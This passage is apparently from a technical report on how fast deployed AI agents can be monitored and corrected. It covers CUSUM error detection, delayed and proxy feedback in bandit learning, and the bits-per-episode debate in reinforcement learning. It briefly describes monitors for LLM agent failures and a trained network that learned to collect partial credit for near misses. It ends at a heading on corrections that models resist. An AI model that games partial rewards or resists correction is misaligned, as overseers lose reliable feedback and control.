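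The input-based method can miss a rise in errors and can also react to harmless shifts in the inputs. When Cao raised the error rate in the travel-time task without changing the inputs, the method missed the change in all 500 runs with the smallest budget, each 200,000 cases long. A hybrid that also made occasional routine checks missed it in 49 runs, and the method that used only past verdicts missed it in two. The income model made fewer errors in Washington, DC, than in California, but the input-based method flagged more than 99% of the cases for checking because the inputs looked different.

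Another way to save money is to mix cheap and expensive checks. Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, start with the best check and switch to a cheaper one when the score falls below zero. They return to the best check when the cheap one gives enough evidence of a change, or after a fixed number of cheap checks. This delays detection by at most a constant compared with using the best check throughout. For the refund agent, the cheap check could be a second language model and the expensive one the supervisor. But Lubenia and Banerjee assume that every check can detect the change, and a second model that also applies the 30-day window would provide no evidence.

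Automated verdicts can also supplement human ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests this on a small question-answering model, and partway through, the questions become too hard for it. Adding another model's predicted verdicts to a limited number of human ones significantly shortened the time to an alarm, and more accurate predictions gave tighter estimates of the error rate.

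Which requests the auditor checks can matter more than how often they check. Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, study an observer who chooses what to observe each time. Lorden's formula still applies, with $D$ now the KL divergence of the most informative choice. Suppose 20 of the 200 daily refund requests are for electronics and include four of the extra mistakes. The error rate for electronics is then 22%, and each electronics check gives 0.35 nats, 13 times as much as a check on a random request. At ten checks a day, checking only electronics cuts the formula's delay from 23 days to less than two.

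The auditor usually won't know that electronics are the problem. Veeravalli and colleagues' procedure estimates the kind of change from recent observations and chooses the most informative check for detecting that change, with a few random choices in case the estimate is wrong. Halme and Koivunen describe a simpler method for separate streams of data, in which the auditor checks one product category until its CUSUM score returns to zero, then moves to the next.

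### Why an agent rarely retests an option it thinks is bad

An auditor can choose which decisions to check, but an agent that learns from its own results gets evidence about an option only when it tries it. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on how often it must do so. It applies to any learner whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of $T$, the number of decisions, in every environment of the kind considered. In the long run, such a learner must try an inferior option at least about

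$$\frac{\ln T}{D}$$

times on average in its first $T$ decisions. Here $D$ is the KL divergence between the option's actual results and those it would give if it were as good as the best option.

The logarithm appears for a reason similar to the one behind Lorden's bound. A learner that wrongly dismisses the best option loses reward in proportion to $T$, so it must keep the probability of that mistake to about $1/T$. This takes about $\ln T$ nats of evidence, and the most efficient learners gather only that much.

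As $T$ grows, the tries become further apart. Suppose the refund agent chooses between two wordings for its 200 replies a day. Customers rate 60% of replies with wording A as helpful and 50% of those with wording B, so $D$ is 0.0204 nats. An efficient learner tries B about 451 times in its first 10,000 replies. At that point it is trying B about once every $DT \approx 204$ replies, or about once a day. After 100,000 replies, it tries B about once every ten days.

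This schedule is efficient if B is worse and stays worse. But the learner follows the same schedule if B has become better, because it can detect the change only by trying B. If B improves after 100,000 replies, the learner needs about 113 days to collect ten new results for B. The longer an agent has worked in a stable environment, the more slowly it discovers that an option it rejected has become the best one.

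### When the estimates are wrong

All the CUSUM figures above assume that the operator knew what error rate to look for. If CUSUM is set up to detect a rise from 2% to 6% and the rate rises only to 3%, the score falls by an average of 0.007 nats per check. Chance runs of wrong verdicts will eventually trigger an alarm, but at a threshold of 9.2 this takes about 9,000 checks, more than twice the 4,158 in the table. The score drifts upwards only if the new error rate is above about 3.7%. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when an agent should retire a stored memory, notes that analyses of misspecified CUSUMs usually assume an upward drift.

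One remedy is to run several CUSUMs at once, for example for rises to 3%, 4%, 6% and 12%, and to raise the alarm when any of them reaches its threshold. Each added CUSUM can cause false alarms, so the thresholds must be slightly higher. For a change of unknown size, Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound in which the evidence required grows from $\ln\gamma$ to about $\ln\gamma + \tfrac{K}{2}\ln\ln\gamma$, where $K$ is the number of unknown quantities. With one unknown error rate and an interval of $\gamma = 10{,}000$, this adds 1.1 nats, or about 42 checks in the refund example. With separate unknown rates for ten product categories, it adds 11.1 nats, which more than doubles the evidence required.

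*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) shows when a single rule can detect every change on a list with a delay that grows no faster than the logarithm of the interval between false alarms. For independent data, such a rule exists exactly when some countable set of tests, each using a fixed number of observations, can distinguish every listed change from normal operation.

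The operator may also be wrong about what is normal. If the agent's usual error rate is 3% rather than 2%, the CUSUM with a threshold of 4.9 gives a false alarm about once a week instead of every 50 days. The problem is worse for free text. As *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes, classic methods often need to know the distribution of normal data or assume it has a simple form, which is impractical for the output of generative models.

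Monitoring systems can learn what is normal from examples. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) fits its monitors only to successful runs and applies CUSUM to how surprising each new step is. The choice of statistical model affects how quickly a monitor detects errors. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a CUSUM that assumed a bell-shaped distribution took 41 tokens (word fragments) to detect that a language model had begun to make things up. At the same false-alarm rate, one that learned its scores from data took 11 to 13, counting only the cases it caught.

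The formulas also treat every observation as independent. *Many Steps into One* cites evidence that language models' errors are correlated, and a refund agent that misreads one rule will get every similar request wrong. If its mistakes always came in groups of three, CUSUM would count each group as three separate pieces of evidence instead of one. False alarms would be much more frequent, and a test correctly adjusted for the grouping would need about three times as many checks, roughly 1,000 instead of 344. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for changes in how each observation depends on earlier ones. Xie and colleagues give a version of CUSUM that does this, but the operator has to know or estimate that dependence both before and after the change.

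The false-alarm interval is an average, so very different rules can have the same one. Cao constructs a rule that usually raises an alarm at the first observation but otherwise waits so long that the average is still high. An operator should therefore also limit the probability of a false alarm within a fixed period. With independent verdicts and a correctly specified baseline, CUSUM with a threshold of $\ln\gamma$ has at most an $m/\gamma$ chance of a false alarm in the first $m$ checks. For the refund agent, a threshold of 9.2 limits that chance to at most 10% in the first 1,000 checks. The lower threshold of 4.9 has no such guarantee, so an operator who uses it should also estimate this probability by simulation.

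## Allowing for late results and a changing environment

The detection times so far assume that the agent receives a verdict as soon as somebody checks a decision. Suppose instead that the retailer's finance team checks every refund decision, but only when it closes the accounts 14 days later. The 200 daily verdicts on decisions made after the policy change carry the same 5.3 nats a day as a prompt auditor's. But for the first 14 days after the change, all the verdicts that arrive concern earlier decisions. The agent makes eight extra mistakes a day during that time, or 112 before the first useful verdict arrives, and the evidence then takes another 1.7 days to build up.

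Infrequent feedback has a different effect from late feedback. With one false alarm every 50 days, as before, Lorden's formula gives a detection time of 23 days for an auditor who promptly checks ten decisions a day. The evidence starts to build up on the first day, and checking 20 decisions a day would cut the time to about 13 days. With the finance team's late verdicts, detection takes 15.7 days, and extra verdicts could shorten only the last 1.7 days.

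### Outstanding decisions

A decision is outstanding from when the agent makes it until its result comes back. With 200 decisions a day and a 14-day wait, the refund agent always has 200 × 14 = 2,800 outstanding decisions. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that the peak number of outstanding decisions largely determines how much delay worsens a learner's performance. This peak stays close to the average even when waits vary. If they vary independently around 14 days, the expected peak over a year is at most about 3,180 by the paper's formula.

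Some waits are only backlogs. An auditor who is 14 days behind can check the newest decisions first, and the delay disappears.

### How much delay adds to regret

The effect of delay depends on where the outcomes come from. If they are random draws from a fixed source, Joulani and colleagues prove that delay adds only a limited amount to regret. Their method keeps a queue of results for each option and gives an ordinary learner one result each time it picks that option. If the queue is empty, the method keeps choosing the option until a result arrives. Draws from the same source are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which decision a result came from. Delay can make the learner overuse an inferior option only by about the number of that option's results that are outstanding. In the earlier example of two reply wordings, which customers found helpful 60% and 50% of the time, a 14-day wait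 would reduce the number of helpful replies by at most 0.1 × 2,800 = 280, however long the agent ran.

The other case is adversarial, which means that the outcomes can follow any sequence, including one that an opponent designed to mislead the learner. Results are then no longer interchangeable. Joulani and colleagues handle this by running several copies of a learner. Each copy makes one decision and then waits for its result. The next decision goes to a free copy, or to a new one if all are waiting. No copy ever experiences a delay, but the copies don't share what they learn. With at most $G$ outstanding decisions the method needs $G+1$ copies, each of which makes about $n/(G+1)$ of the $n$ decisions. If one learner's regret without delay is at most $f(n)$, the total is at most

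$$(G+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{n}{G+1}\right).$$

For a square-root bound, $f(n) = c\sqrt{n}$, this equals $\sqrt{G+1} \times c\sqrt{n}$. With 2,800 outstanding decisions, the bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2801} \approx 53$. The refund agent would need 2,801 copies, and each would make only three or four decisions in 50 days.

Joulani and colleagues could not prove that delay must multiply regret for bandit learners, which see only the results of their own choices. *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2019) later achieved regret of order $\sqrt{kn} + \sqrt{D \ln k}$ for $k$ options, where $D$ is the sum of all the delays. This is the best possible up to a constant factor. By this formula, 2,800 outstanding decisions raise the bound by a factor of about 32 with two options and 12 with a hundred. Delay now adds a term instead of multiplying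 the regret, but unlike the term for a fixed source, this one keeps growing with the number of decisions. Zimmert and Seldin also show that a learner can leave a few very late results out of the total delay, which adds about one point of regret for each, so one dispute that lasts a year need not slow everything else.

The fixed-source result is the better guide for the refund agent as long as the return policy stays the same, but the adversarial result matters more if fraudsters study which requests the agent approves. An operator who can't tell which case applies can use the method in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022), which has near-optimal guarantees for both cases when the delay is fixed.

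### Variation budgets

A policy change fits neither case well, because the outcomes are still random draws but their source has changed. A bandit problem is called non-stationary when its options' average rewards change over time. The best fixed action is a poor standard for such problems. If one wording works best until June and another afterwards, an agent that always used either would do badly for half the year. Researchers therefore often measure dynamic regret, the reward lost compared with taking the best action at each moment.

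Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total change with a variation budget $V$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_k \left|\mu^k_{t+1} - \mu^k_t\right| \le V,$$

where $\mu^k_t$ is the average reward of option $k$ at decision $t$. If the share of customers who find a wording helpful falls from 60% to 40%, this uses 0.2 of the budget, whether it happens overnight or over a year. Besbes and colleagues prove that the best possible dynamic regret is of order $(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$ for $K$ options, apart from a factor logarithmic in $K$. With two options, a budget of 1 and 10,000 decisions, that is about 585, compared with about 141 if nothing changes. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, so does the regret, and the agent's average loss per decision never shrinks.

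The formula balances remembering against forgetting. Suppose the agent discards what it has learned after every $\Delta$ decisions. It loses about $\sqrt{\Delta}$ points each time it relearns, or $T/\sqrt{\Delta}$ in total, and up to about $V\Delta$ points by acting on outdated results. These losses are equal when $\Delta$ is about $(T/V)^{2/3}$. Besbes and colleagues' own restart rule gives 518 decisions in this example, or 2.6 days for the refund agent. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that restarting, keeping only a recent window of results, and gradually discounting old results all achieve the best possible order of regret, so an operator can choose whichever is easiest to build.

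All this assumes that results arrive immediately. If results took 14 days, an agent that restarted every 2.6 days would forget each decision long before its result came back.

### When the environment changes faster than results return

Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, point out that if the environment changes abruptly every $D$ decisions and results take $D$ decisions to arrive, every result is obsolete on arrival and the agent can learn nothing useful from it. More generally, a learner that uses only the late results pays for the delay again after every change. With $\Gamma$ changes in $T$ decisions, its worst-case dynamic regret is at least of order

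$$\sqrt{K(\Gamma+1)T} + (\Gamma+1)D,$$

up to a maximum of $T$.

The table applies this to the refund agent. It assumes that each policy change makes another 4% of decisions wrong and that the agent corrects itself 15.7 days later, a delay that doesn't include the time for uptake and repair.

| Policy changes a year | Days between changes | Share of the year spent on an outdated policy | Extra wrong decisions a year |
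|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365 | 4% | 130 |
| 4 | 91 | 17% | 500 |
| 12 | 30 | 52% | 1,500 |
| 26 | 14 | 100% | 2,900 |

In the last row, the agent always adopts each policy about two days after the retailer has replaced it. A better learning algorithm can't fix this, so the retailer has to tell the agent about changes directly, get results sooner or find an earlier signal.

An agent also has reason to change its behaviour gradually when many of its decisions are still awaiting results. *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (2026) studies learners that adjust a quantity, such as a price, and shows that delay acts like a penalty on each adjustment, proportional to the number of missing results. A learner can therefore adapt faster when fewer results are missing.

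### Early proxies for late outcomes

A proxy is an early signal that helps predict a late outcome, as cholesterol levels help predict heart disease. Spotify uses proxies to recommend new podcasts. It wants to recommend shows that listeners return to over two months, but a new show has no two-month results yet.

In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) predict the result from each day's listening. Their model learns from 200 older shows how often listeners come back and how closely early listening is related to later listening. For a new show, it starts with a forecast based on those shows, then updates the forecast and its uncertainty every day. The method draws a plausible value for each show from its forecast and recommends the show with the highest, so uncertain shows are still sometimes recommended. With enough listeners, eight days of data explained half of the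 variation between shows, and a month explained 95%.

They compared methods by replaying records of 200 other shows. A learner that waited for complete results chose almost blindly for 60 days. Another used a single proxy, whether listeners came back the day after discovering a show. It kept pace with the full method for about a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on a few shows that were not the best.

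Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in a second paper titled *Impatient Bandits*, report a two-month trial of the forecasts on Spotify with hundreds of millions of users. The comparison group's recommendations used only complete 60-day results. For recently released shows, the forecasts made displayed recommendations nearly 30% more likely to lead someone to try a show, and increased listening per recommendation over the next 60 days by more than 50%. The method needed past data to form a useful starting forecast. In simulations with an uninformative one, it did about as badly as waiting for complete results.

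### How a proxy can mislead

A proxy works only while its relationship to the outcome stays the same. In *Delayed Bandits*, Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023) prove that early signals don't improve the worst-case order of regret if this relationship can change arbitrarily. If the relationship is stable, early signals help when the number of possible signals is smaller than the number of decisions in the delay. With two options, five possible signals and a delay of 2,800 decisions, they reduce the order of regret by a factor of 20.

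The refund agent could use customers' replies as a proxy, since most arrive within a day. Before the policy change, a happy customer with a refund almost always meant a correct decision. Afterwards, some happy customers were wrongly refunded for headphones they returned after 20 days, so the proxy becomes misleading just when the agent most needs it.

A proxy can also miss part of an action's effect. Vernade and colleagues tested this in a simulation without delays, using a learner that assumes an action affects the reward only through the early signal. In 30% of rounds, the signal was random and the reward depended directly on the action. When this direct effect reversed which of two options was better, the learner failed to find the better one, but a standard learner that ignored the signals did. A completely uninformative proxy may do less harm. In tests on data from GitHub and an online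 marketplace, *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (2018) found that learners with uninformative proxies performed as well as a baseline without proxies.

Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, avoid trusting the proxy by using it mainly to decide which true outcomes to pay for. Their method checks a case more often when the outcome would help to choose between competing policies and when the proxy leaves more doubt about it. If the proxy predicts an outcome $h$ and the method checks the case with probability $\rho$, it records $h$ for an unchecked case and

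$$h + \frac{Y - h}{\rho}$$

for a checked one, where $Y$ is the true outcome. Suppose that customers' replies suggest a 90% chance that a decision was right, the supervisor checks one such case in ten, and only half of these decisions are actually right. The method records 0.9 for each unchecked case, 1.9 for each checked decision that was right and −8.1 for each that was wrong. These average 0.5, which is the true rate, even though the proxy is badly wrong. The individual figures vary widely, however, so the average is reliable only over many cases. The method also assumes that a paid-for outcome arrives at once, as the supervisor's verdict would and the finance team's would not.

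### Finding the decision behind a late result

Late results can arrive out of order, and by then the agent may have changed. Joulani and colleagues assume that every result comes with a label identifying its decision. Without such labels, an operator can mistake a successful repair for a failure. When someone corrects the refund agent's return windows, 2,800 decisions still have no verdict, and many of them followed the old rule. For the next 14 days the finance team's verdicts show an error rate of about 6%, enough for a freshly reset CUSUM to raise the alarm within two days. If each decision's record includes which version of the instructions the agent followed, the operator can leave out the verdicts on decisions made under the old version.

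Sometimes an agent receives only a total, such as the day's losses from disputed payments, and can't tell which decisions contributed to it. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) shows that a learner can still keep the effect of delay to an added term in its total loss if it knows the expected delay or a limit on it. The result applies to outcomes from a fixed source, and the method doesn't identify the individual decisions that someone may need to reverse.

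A long task raises the same problem within a single result. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes records of dozens or hundreds of steps in which one early decision causes the eventual failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a coding task in which a wrong decision at step 7 may stay hidden until the tests fail much later. The same survey reports that the frontier models tested on Who&When, a benchmark for this problem, were very poor at finding the exact step. Finding the responsible agent in a team is a coarser task, and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) scores it separately because a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step.

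An operator can test a suspected cause by changing it and running the task again. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes a method called DoVer that changes an intermediate state to see whether the failure goes away. For a wrongly refused jacket return, the operator could rerun the request with a 60-day window in the agent's instructions. If the agent now approves it, the old window probably caused the refusal. A language model's answers vary, so the operator should run both versions several times.

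## Measuring how much one outcome can teach

A result that arrives on time and carries the right label may still contain very little information. The barest kind of result is a pass or a fail. If an agent passes with probability $p$, weighting the information in a pass and in a fail by how often each occurs gives an average of

$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

bits. This average, called the entropy of the result, peaks at 1 bit when the agent passes half the time. At a pass rate of 1%, a pass would carry 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 fail and each failure carries only 0.0145 bits, so the average is 0.08 bits. If someone instead shows the agent a correct answer that it had a 1% chance of producing, it gets the full 6.6 bits every time.

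| Pass rate | Bits from a pass/fail result | Bits from seeing a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10 |

The first row is typical of deployed agents. An agent that is right 99% of the time gets as little information from each verdict as one that is wrong 99% of the time.

Only part of this information is relevant to any particular belief. When the refund agent's error rate is 6%, an auditor's verdict has an entropy of 0.33 bits but gives only 0.039 bits of evidence that the rate has risen from 2%. Most of the rest reflects which requests happened to go wrong.

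*sft v rl* (2025), which proves several such limits for a toy model, points out that an agent with a pass rate of $p$ needs about $1/p$ attempts to find a correct answer by itself. The agent therefore still learns at most one bit per attempt. A demonstration teaches more because someone else has already done the search.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tested the count on a small neural network that had to memorise one number out of $N$. When the feedback gave the number itself, the network needed two attempts, whatever $N$ was. When the feedback gave only whether each guess was right, it needed 19 attempts for $N = 10$, 129 for $N = 100$ and 599 for $N = 500$. For $N = 100$, the entropy formula predicts about 82 guesses (6.6 bits at 0.08 bits per guess), which is roughly the right size. A similar test on a language model failed (only three of 120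 training runs succeeded), so this evidence covers only a very simple case.

### Sparse rewards

A sparse reward is a score that comes rarely, often only once at the end of a long task. Suppose the retailer installs new payment software that requires the refund agent to choose one of ten options at each of eight steps. The software reports only whether the refund went through, and only one of the $10^8$ (100 million) possible sequences works. An agent that knows nothing about the software may need 100 million attempts, which would take nearly 1,400 years at 200 a day.

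Picking one sequence out of 100 million takes only $\log_2 10^8 \approx 26.6$ bits, about as much information as 27 coin tosses. But when an attempt has a one-in-100-million chance of success, its outcome provides less than a millionth of a bit on average. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes the same barrier in training language models, where the space containing the useful signals grows exponentially with task length.

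Some prior knowledge greatly increases the information in each result. If the agent picks the right option 90% of the time at each of the eight steps, it gets all eight right 43% of the time, and each result carries 0.99 bits. If it picks correctly half the time, it succeeds once in 256 attempts on average, and each result carries 0.04 bits.

An operator can find the shortest possible correction time by dividing the information the agent lacks by its feedback bandwidth. Suppose the retailer has ten product categories, each with a return window of 14, 30 or 60 days, and every combination is equally likely. The agent lacks $\log_2 3^{10} \approx 15.8$ bits. If its only feedback is one pass-or-fail result a day, it needs at least about 16 days on average, however cleverly it experiments. If it passes only when all ten windows are right, it will need far longer, but it could learn all ten at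 once by reading the published policy.

Partial credit can make a reward less sparse, but it can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. In the memorisation experiment, another version of the network received more reward for guesses closer to the number. It needed 7,004 attempts for $N = 10$ and hadn't finished after 10,000 for the larger problems, because it learned to collect credit for near misses.

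### The value of an explanation

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) measures how much easier a task becomes when the feedback explains more. In its framework, the agent acts and reads text about what it did, but never sees the reward. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which describes the task and determines the reward and feedback for every action.

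The transfer eluder dimension measures how hard it is to learn from feedback. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward is still in doubt after the feedback on all the earlier ones. A reward is in doubt if the earlier feedback doesn't distinguish between two hypotheses that predict clearly different rewards for the action. The dimension is small when one piece of feedback settles the rewards of many actions.

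Xu, Nie and colleagues calculate the orders of magnitude below for a task with $L$ steps and $\lvert S\rvert$ options at each step. The last column applies them to the payment software, without constant factors.

| Feedback on an attempt | Example | Transfer eluder dimension | With 10 options and 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | "Refund failed" | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 100,000,000 |
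| The place of the first error | "Step 3 is wrong" | $\lvert S\rvert L$ | 80 |
| A correction of the first error | "Step 3 should be 'original card'" | $L$ | 8 |
| A full demonstration | All eight correct options | Constant | 1 |

An agent that learns where its first error is can work out one step at a time, trying up to ten options at each. If it also learns the correct option for that step, it needs only about one attempt per step.

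The largest drop in the table comes from a very short message, such as "Step 3 is wrong." There are only nine possible reports (an error at one of eight steps, or none), so a report can't carry more than $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits. For an agent that starts out guessing, such a report carries about 0.5 bits on average, still nearly two million times as much as the bare result.

The length of a message is therefore a poor guide to its value. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose training models on written advice instead of scores. They use "feedback bandwidth" to mean the capacity of a single piece of feedback, and calculate that a score from 1 to 10 can carry at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of text can carry at most 17,600. They warn that these are only channel capacities, and that the usable information in a text can be much smaller.

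### When the table applies

Xu, Nie and colleagues assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses and that the agent can work out what each action would earn under any of them. They also assume that the agent can check whether a hypothesis fits a piece of feedback, and that the feedback is unbiased, which means that on average the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other.

The refund agent can break these assumptions in two ways. If its memory has a single entry for all return windows, its hypotheses don't include the truth. If it treats a customer's thanks as a sign that it was right to approve a refund, its feedback about headphones favours the old 30-day window over the true 14-day one, and longer and warmer thanks would strengthen the mistake.

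Someone also has to find the first error, which the Who&When results showed is hard in a long task. The payment software can easily report where that error occurred only if it checks each step as the agent takes it.

Xu, Nie and colleagues prove that the dimension is no larger than the corresponding measure for learning from rewards alone, provided the feedback reveals at least as much as the reward would and the agent can extract that information. If the feedback is random text, the dimension is infinite. A task with a large dimension can still be easy, though. If the feedback names the best action, an agent can learn the task in one step, even where the rewards of all the other actions remain unknown and the dimension is infinite.

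They also give an algorithm, HELiX, which discards hypotheses that don't fit the feedback. If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it tries the action with the highest reward predicted by any remaining hypothesis. Its regret over $T$ decisions grows at most as $T^{3/4}$ times the square root of the dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the set of hypotheses. Learning where the first error is, instead of only the result, lowers this bound by a factor of about 1,100.

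In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, a version of HELiX built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally scored higher than an agent that formed one hypothesis and acted on it immediately. This version relies on the language model to propose varied hypotheses and to score actions fairly under each. Xu, Nie and colleagues say that some models may not be able to do this.

### When every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning trains a model to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) describes GRPO, a common version for language models. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average, making above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.

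If every attempt fails, they all equal the average and this comparison teaches the model nothing. With eight attempts at a pass rate of 1%, the chance that a group contains at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 7.7\%.$$

The other 92.3% of groups use computing power without providing a training signal. The same happens at a 99% pass rate, where most groups contain only successes. At a 50% pass rate, more than 99% of groups have mixed results.

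Larger groups help. With 64 attempts at a pass rate of 1%, 47% of groups contain a success, but each group takes eight times as much compute. Trainers can also run more problems than they need and keep only those with mixed results. This makes every update useful, but the discarded attempts still use compute. Neither remedy helps much with the payment software, where even a million random attempts have a 1% chance of including a success.

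For problems with exactly one right answer, *sft v rl* proves that a group of $K$ attempts gives at most $\log_2(K+1)$ bits about that answer, or 3.2 bits for eight attempts. Groups often give much less, because repeated answers add no information.

An operator who tests instructions by trial and error can get stuck in the same way. If eight versions of the refund agent's instructions all fail to get a payment through, the operator has no reason from those results to prefer any of them, even though one may have got seven steps right.

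### The dispute over bits per episode

Researchers disagree about how much these small numbers limit reinforcement learning. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, argues that the usual training methods learn roughly one bit per episode (one complete attempt at a task). These methods, called policy gradients, multiply a list of numbers by a single score. The list specifies how to change each weight to make the attempt more likely, and it depends only on the model and the attempt. Only the score depends on what the task rewards. By the data-processing inequality, the update can't contain more information about the reward than the score does, however many weights it changes.

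Schulman and colleagues tested a consequence of this argument. Training on 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each provides at most about 320,000 bits, so a small add-on to the model should be able to store it all. They kept the weights of Llama-3.1-8B fixed and trained an add-on with 3 million parameters. This worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters. The result is good evidence that the training needs little storage, but it doesn't measure how much the model learned from each episode. They add that a model which never receives a reward learns nothing, and that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. An agent that also learned to predict its observations might learn much more from each episode.

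Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares this with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each token of a huge body of text. Ord estimates that pretraining offers about 3 bits per token for most of its course. Reinforcement learning on the long reasoning problems of 2025 offered less than one bit per 10,000 tokens, and on the longest agent tasks less than one bit per million. Dwarkesh Patel adds that a model usually starts with a pass rate far below 50%, so it gets much less than one bit from most episodes.

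Ord expects reinforcement learning to make models very skilled at the tasks developers train them on, but to bring less improvement elsewhere than pretraining did. Ord notes, however, that the count of bits is only an upper limit and that some bits, such as those specifying the exact wording of a hasty online comment, have little value. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from 100 times more computation when the model is in use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on this scaling.

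Beren Millidge, in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), accepts the count but not the conclusion that reinforcement learning must be inefficient. Models often improve greatly in as few as ten training steps. Reinforcement learning also beats further training on the model's own successful attempts, even though that training provides a signal on every token. Millidge argues that most of those signals have little to do with success. They train the model to reproduce incidental wording, which acts as noise, whereas the reward concerns only the task. A strong pretrained model already has most of the ability it needs, so a few relevant bits are enough.

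A few bits can be enough to correct an agent's mistake. The refund agent can already apply a return window, so to correct its belief about electronics, it only has to learn which of three windows is right. That takes at most 1.6 bits and would prevent four wrongful approvals a day.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for Millidge's view in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They changed only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, in a version of Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised its score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it to only 83%. The researchers suggest that, over many attempts, features that lead to success consistently correlate with the reward, while irrelevant variation averages out.

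Some of the gain may have come from knowledge the model already had. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have been pretrained on similar problems, and that 13 trained parameters may be enough to make a model write longer solutions but not to teach it mathematics. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance. All the experiments used maths problems.

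### What would settle it

Both sides agree that the starting model matters. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves how much it matters in a simplified setting, where the model learns only its final layer and each problem has one correct response. If the pretrained model has a chance $\alpha$ of producing that response, the number of scored attempts needed grows as $1/\alpha$. On problems where the pretrained model does no better than random guessing, the number can grow as $k^N$, where $N$ is the length of the response and $k$ is the number of options at each position. No method that uses only final results can avoid this in the worst case. Scoring every step reduces $k^N$ to about $Nk$. With eight positions and ten options, $k^N$ is 100 million and $Nk$ is 80, as in the table.

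The count explains why training stalls when a model almost never succeeds, and why small add-ons can hold everything it learns. Millidge explains why a capable model can improve so fast on so little information. The two accounts differ most on whether extra information unrelated to the task helps, and on why the gains are narrow. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists as an open problem the question of when pass/fail rewards are enough and when learning requires richer feedback.

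An experiment could separate the two accounts by giving copies of one model the same number of attempts at tasks it already completes about half the time, but different feedback. One copy would learn from passes and fails, another from every token of its own successful attempts, and a third from passes and fails plus the location of the first error. If the number of bits matters most, the copy that learns from every token should improve most. If relevance matters most, that copy should improve least, and the copy that learns where its errors are should improve most. Schulman and Ord don't make the first prediction, because both treat the number of bits as an upper limit. The comparison by Morris and colleagues comes close to this design, but their supervised models learned from solutions they hadn't written themselves, which may have added to the difference.

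To test Ord's prediction about breadth, the researchers could train two copies of a model on the same number of pass/fail results, one on a single kind of task and the other on a hundred kinds, then test both on tasks that neither had practised. If scarce information keeps the gains narrow, varying the tasks shouldn't help much. Millidge attributes the narrowness to rewards that cover only a few kinds of task. If that is the cause, the copy with more varied practice should improve more widely.

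Both tests need a copy that receives random scores. Random scores contain no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement in that copy must have another cause. The researchers should also decide in advance which training run to report. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that picking one of eight finished runs by its results can add up to three bits of information, and notes that even so few bits can accompany a large difference in score.

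## Checking whether the agent acts on contrary evidence

Prompt, detailed feedback shortens correction time only if the agent acts on it. The earlier table of the refund agent's waits allowed only ten minutes for this step, called uptake. If the agent reads every complaint and still refuses refunds on jackets after 30 days, the wait lasts until a person steps in.

### Corrections that models resist

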